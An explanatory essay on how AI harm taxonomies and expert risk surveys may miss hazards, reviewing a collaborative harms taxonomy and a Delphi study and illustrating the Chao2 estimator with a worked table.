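People can describe harms that never reach a newspaper or a court. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) presents a list meant for the general public to understand and use. More than 25 volunteers from different countries and professions answered an open call and met at least every two weeks from June 2023.

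The group surveyed about 50 users of the AIAAIC Repository, another collection of AI incidents, and reviewed existing taxonomies and human rights charters. It then asked outside experts to comment on a draft. Between February and April 2024, members tested the categories by making over 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents. They changed definitions when people classified the same incident differently.

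The resulting taxonomy has nine types of harm, divided into 69 specific harms. Abercrombie and colleagues compared the nine types with eight other taxonomies, and each type appears in at least three of them. The least common are harms to autonomy, reputation and the environment. So the consultation produced no type of harm that all eight lacked. The specific harms include some finer distinctions, such as between damage to one person's health and damage to public health, but the comparison covered only the nine types.

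The group began with existing taxonomies and deliberately restricted its list to near-term and documented harms, so it had little chance of finding a danger that nobody had described. People who volunteer for an AI working group also differ from most people affected by AI. A warehouse worker whose shifts depend on an algorithm may never hear of the open call, and the group had not yet tested the taxonomy with outsiders. Interviews that begin with an open question, before anyone sees a list of categories, would be a better way to look for missing hazards.

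Expert surveys have the same problem if they begin with a fixed list. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to rate the repository's 24 risks in a three-round Delphi study, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and can revise their own. The ratings can show which of these risks experts consider most severe, but they can't identify risks missing from the list.

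The study did reveal a hazard missing from its own severity scale, whose ten areas of harm did not include harm to AI systems. Experts who rated AI welfare had to adapt the column for human and civil rights, and several said their answers reflected confusion about the question. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of the main charts for this reason. They acknowledge that the scale doesn't directly include harm to animals either. The taxonomies also tend to omit both subjects, which suggests that tools for measuring severity can have the same gaps as lists of risks.

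### Estimating how many categories are missing

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count species. If many species turn up in only one trap, more traps would probably catch new ones. If nearly every species has turned up in several traps, the search is probably close to complete. The Chao2 formula, named after the statistician Anne Chao, turns this idea into an estimate:

Estimated total = *S* + *Q*₁² ÷ (2*Q*₂)

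For taxonomies, *S* is the number of categories found, *Q*₁ the number found in exactly one document, and *Q*₂ the number found in exactly two. The second part of the formula estimates how many categories exist but appear in none of the documents.

The reasoning is simplest if all categories are equally common. Suppose there are many documents and each category appears in an average of λ of them. If the documents are independent, the chances that a category appears in none, one or two are about *e*^(−λ), λ*e*^(−λ) and λ²*e*^(−λ) ÷ 2. Squaring the chance of appearing in one and dividing by twice the chance of appearing in two gives *e*^(−λ), the chance of appearing in none. When some categories are more common than others, the formula tends to give a minimum for the number that appear in none, because it can't account for categories so rare that they hardly appear in the data.

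The table shows an invented example and two changes that have nothing to do with discovering hazards.

| Situation | *S* | *Q*₁ | *Q*₂ | Estimated total | Estimated missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original documents | 12 | 4 | 2 | 12 + 16 ÷ 4 = 16 | 4 |
| A new review copies two categories that were in one document each | 12 | 2 | 4 | 12 + 4 ÷ 8 = 12.5 | 0.5 |
| Instead, a coder merges two such categories into common ones | 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 + 4 ÷ 4 = 11 | 1 |

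Copying hazards from one taxonomy into another makes the search look almost complete because the formula counts the second appearance as an independent discovery. Merging categories has a similar effect because it removes the rare ones, on which the estimate depends. Both practices are common in work on AI risks.

The repository's coverage table shows how misleading this estimate can be. No subdomain appears in exactly one document, and only AI welfare appears in exactly two, so the estimate is 24 + 0² ÷ 2 = 24, which implies that no subdomains are missing. Yet the team had already placed Coghlan and Parker's paper on harm to animals under environmental harm. If harm to animals had its own column and appeared in no other document, the estimate would be 25 + 1² ÷ 2 = 25.5.

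Using the unmerged entries instead causes the opposite error. Almost every entry has its own wording, so if only one of them appeared in two documents, the formula would predict about 1.5 million missing risks. The result therefore depends almost entirely on how coders decide whether two descriptions refer to the same hazard.

Chao2 also assumes that the set of categories stays the same while people collect the documents, but new AI systems can create hazards that earlier authors could not have listed. And if every author ignores a hazard for the same reason, more documents of the same kind won't reveal it, so the estimate can't include it.

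None of the main meta-reviews of AI risks reports a Chao2 estimate, and it is unclear whether anyone has calculated one for this subject. A fair test would count each family of related documents once, define the categories before merging rare ones, and repeat the calculation at several levels of detail. If the estimates ranged from one missing category to 50, researchers would learn more by spending the time on interviews.
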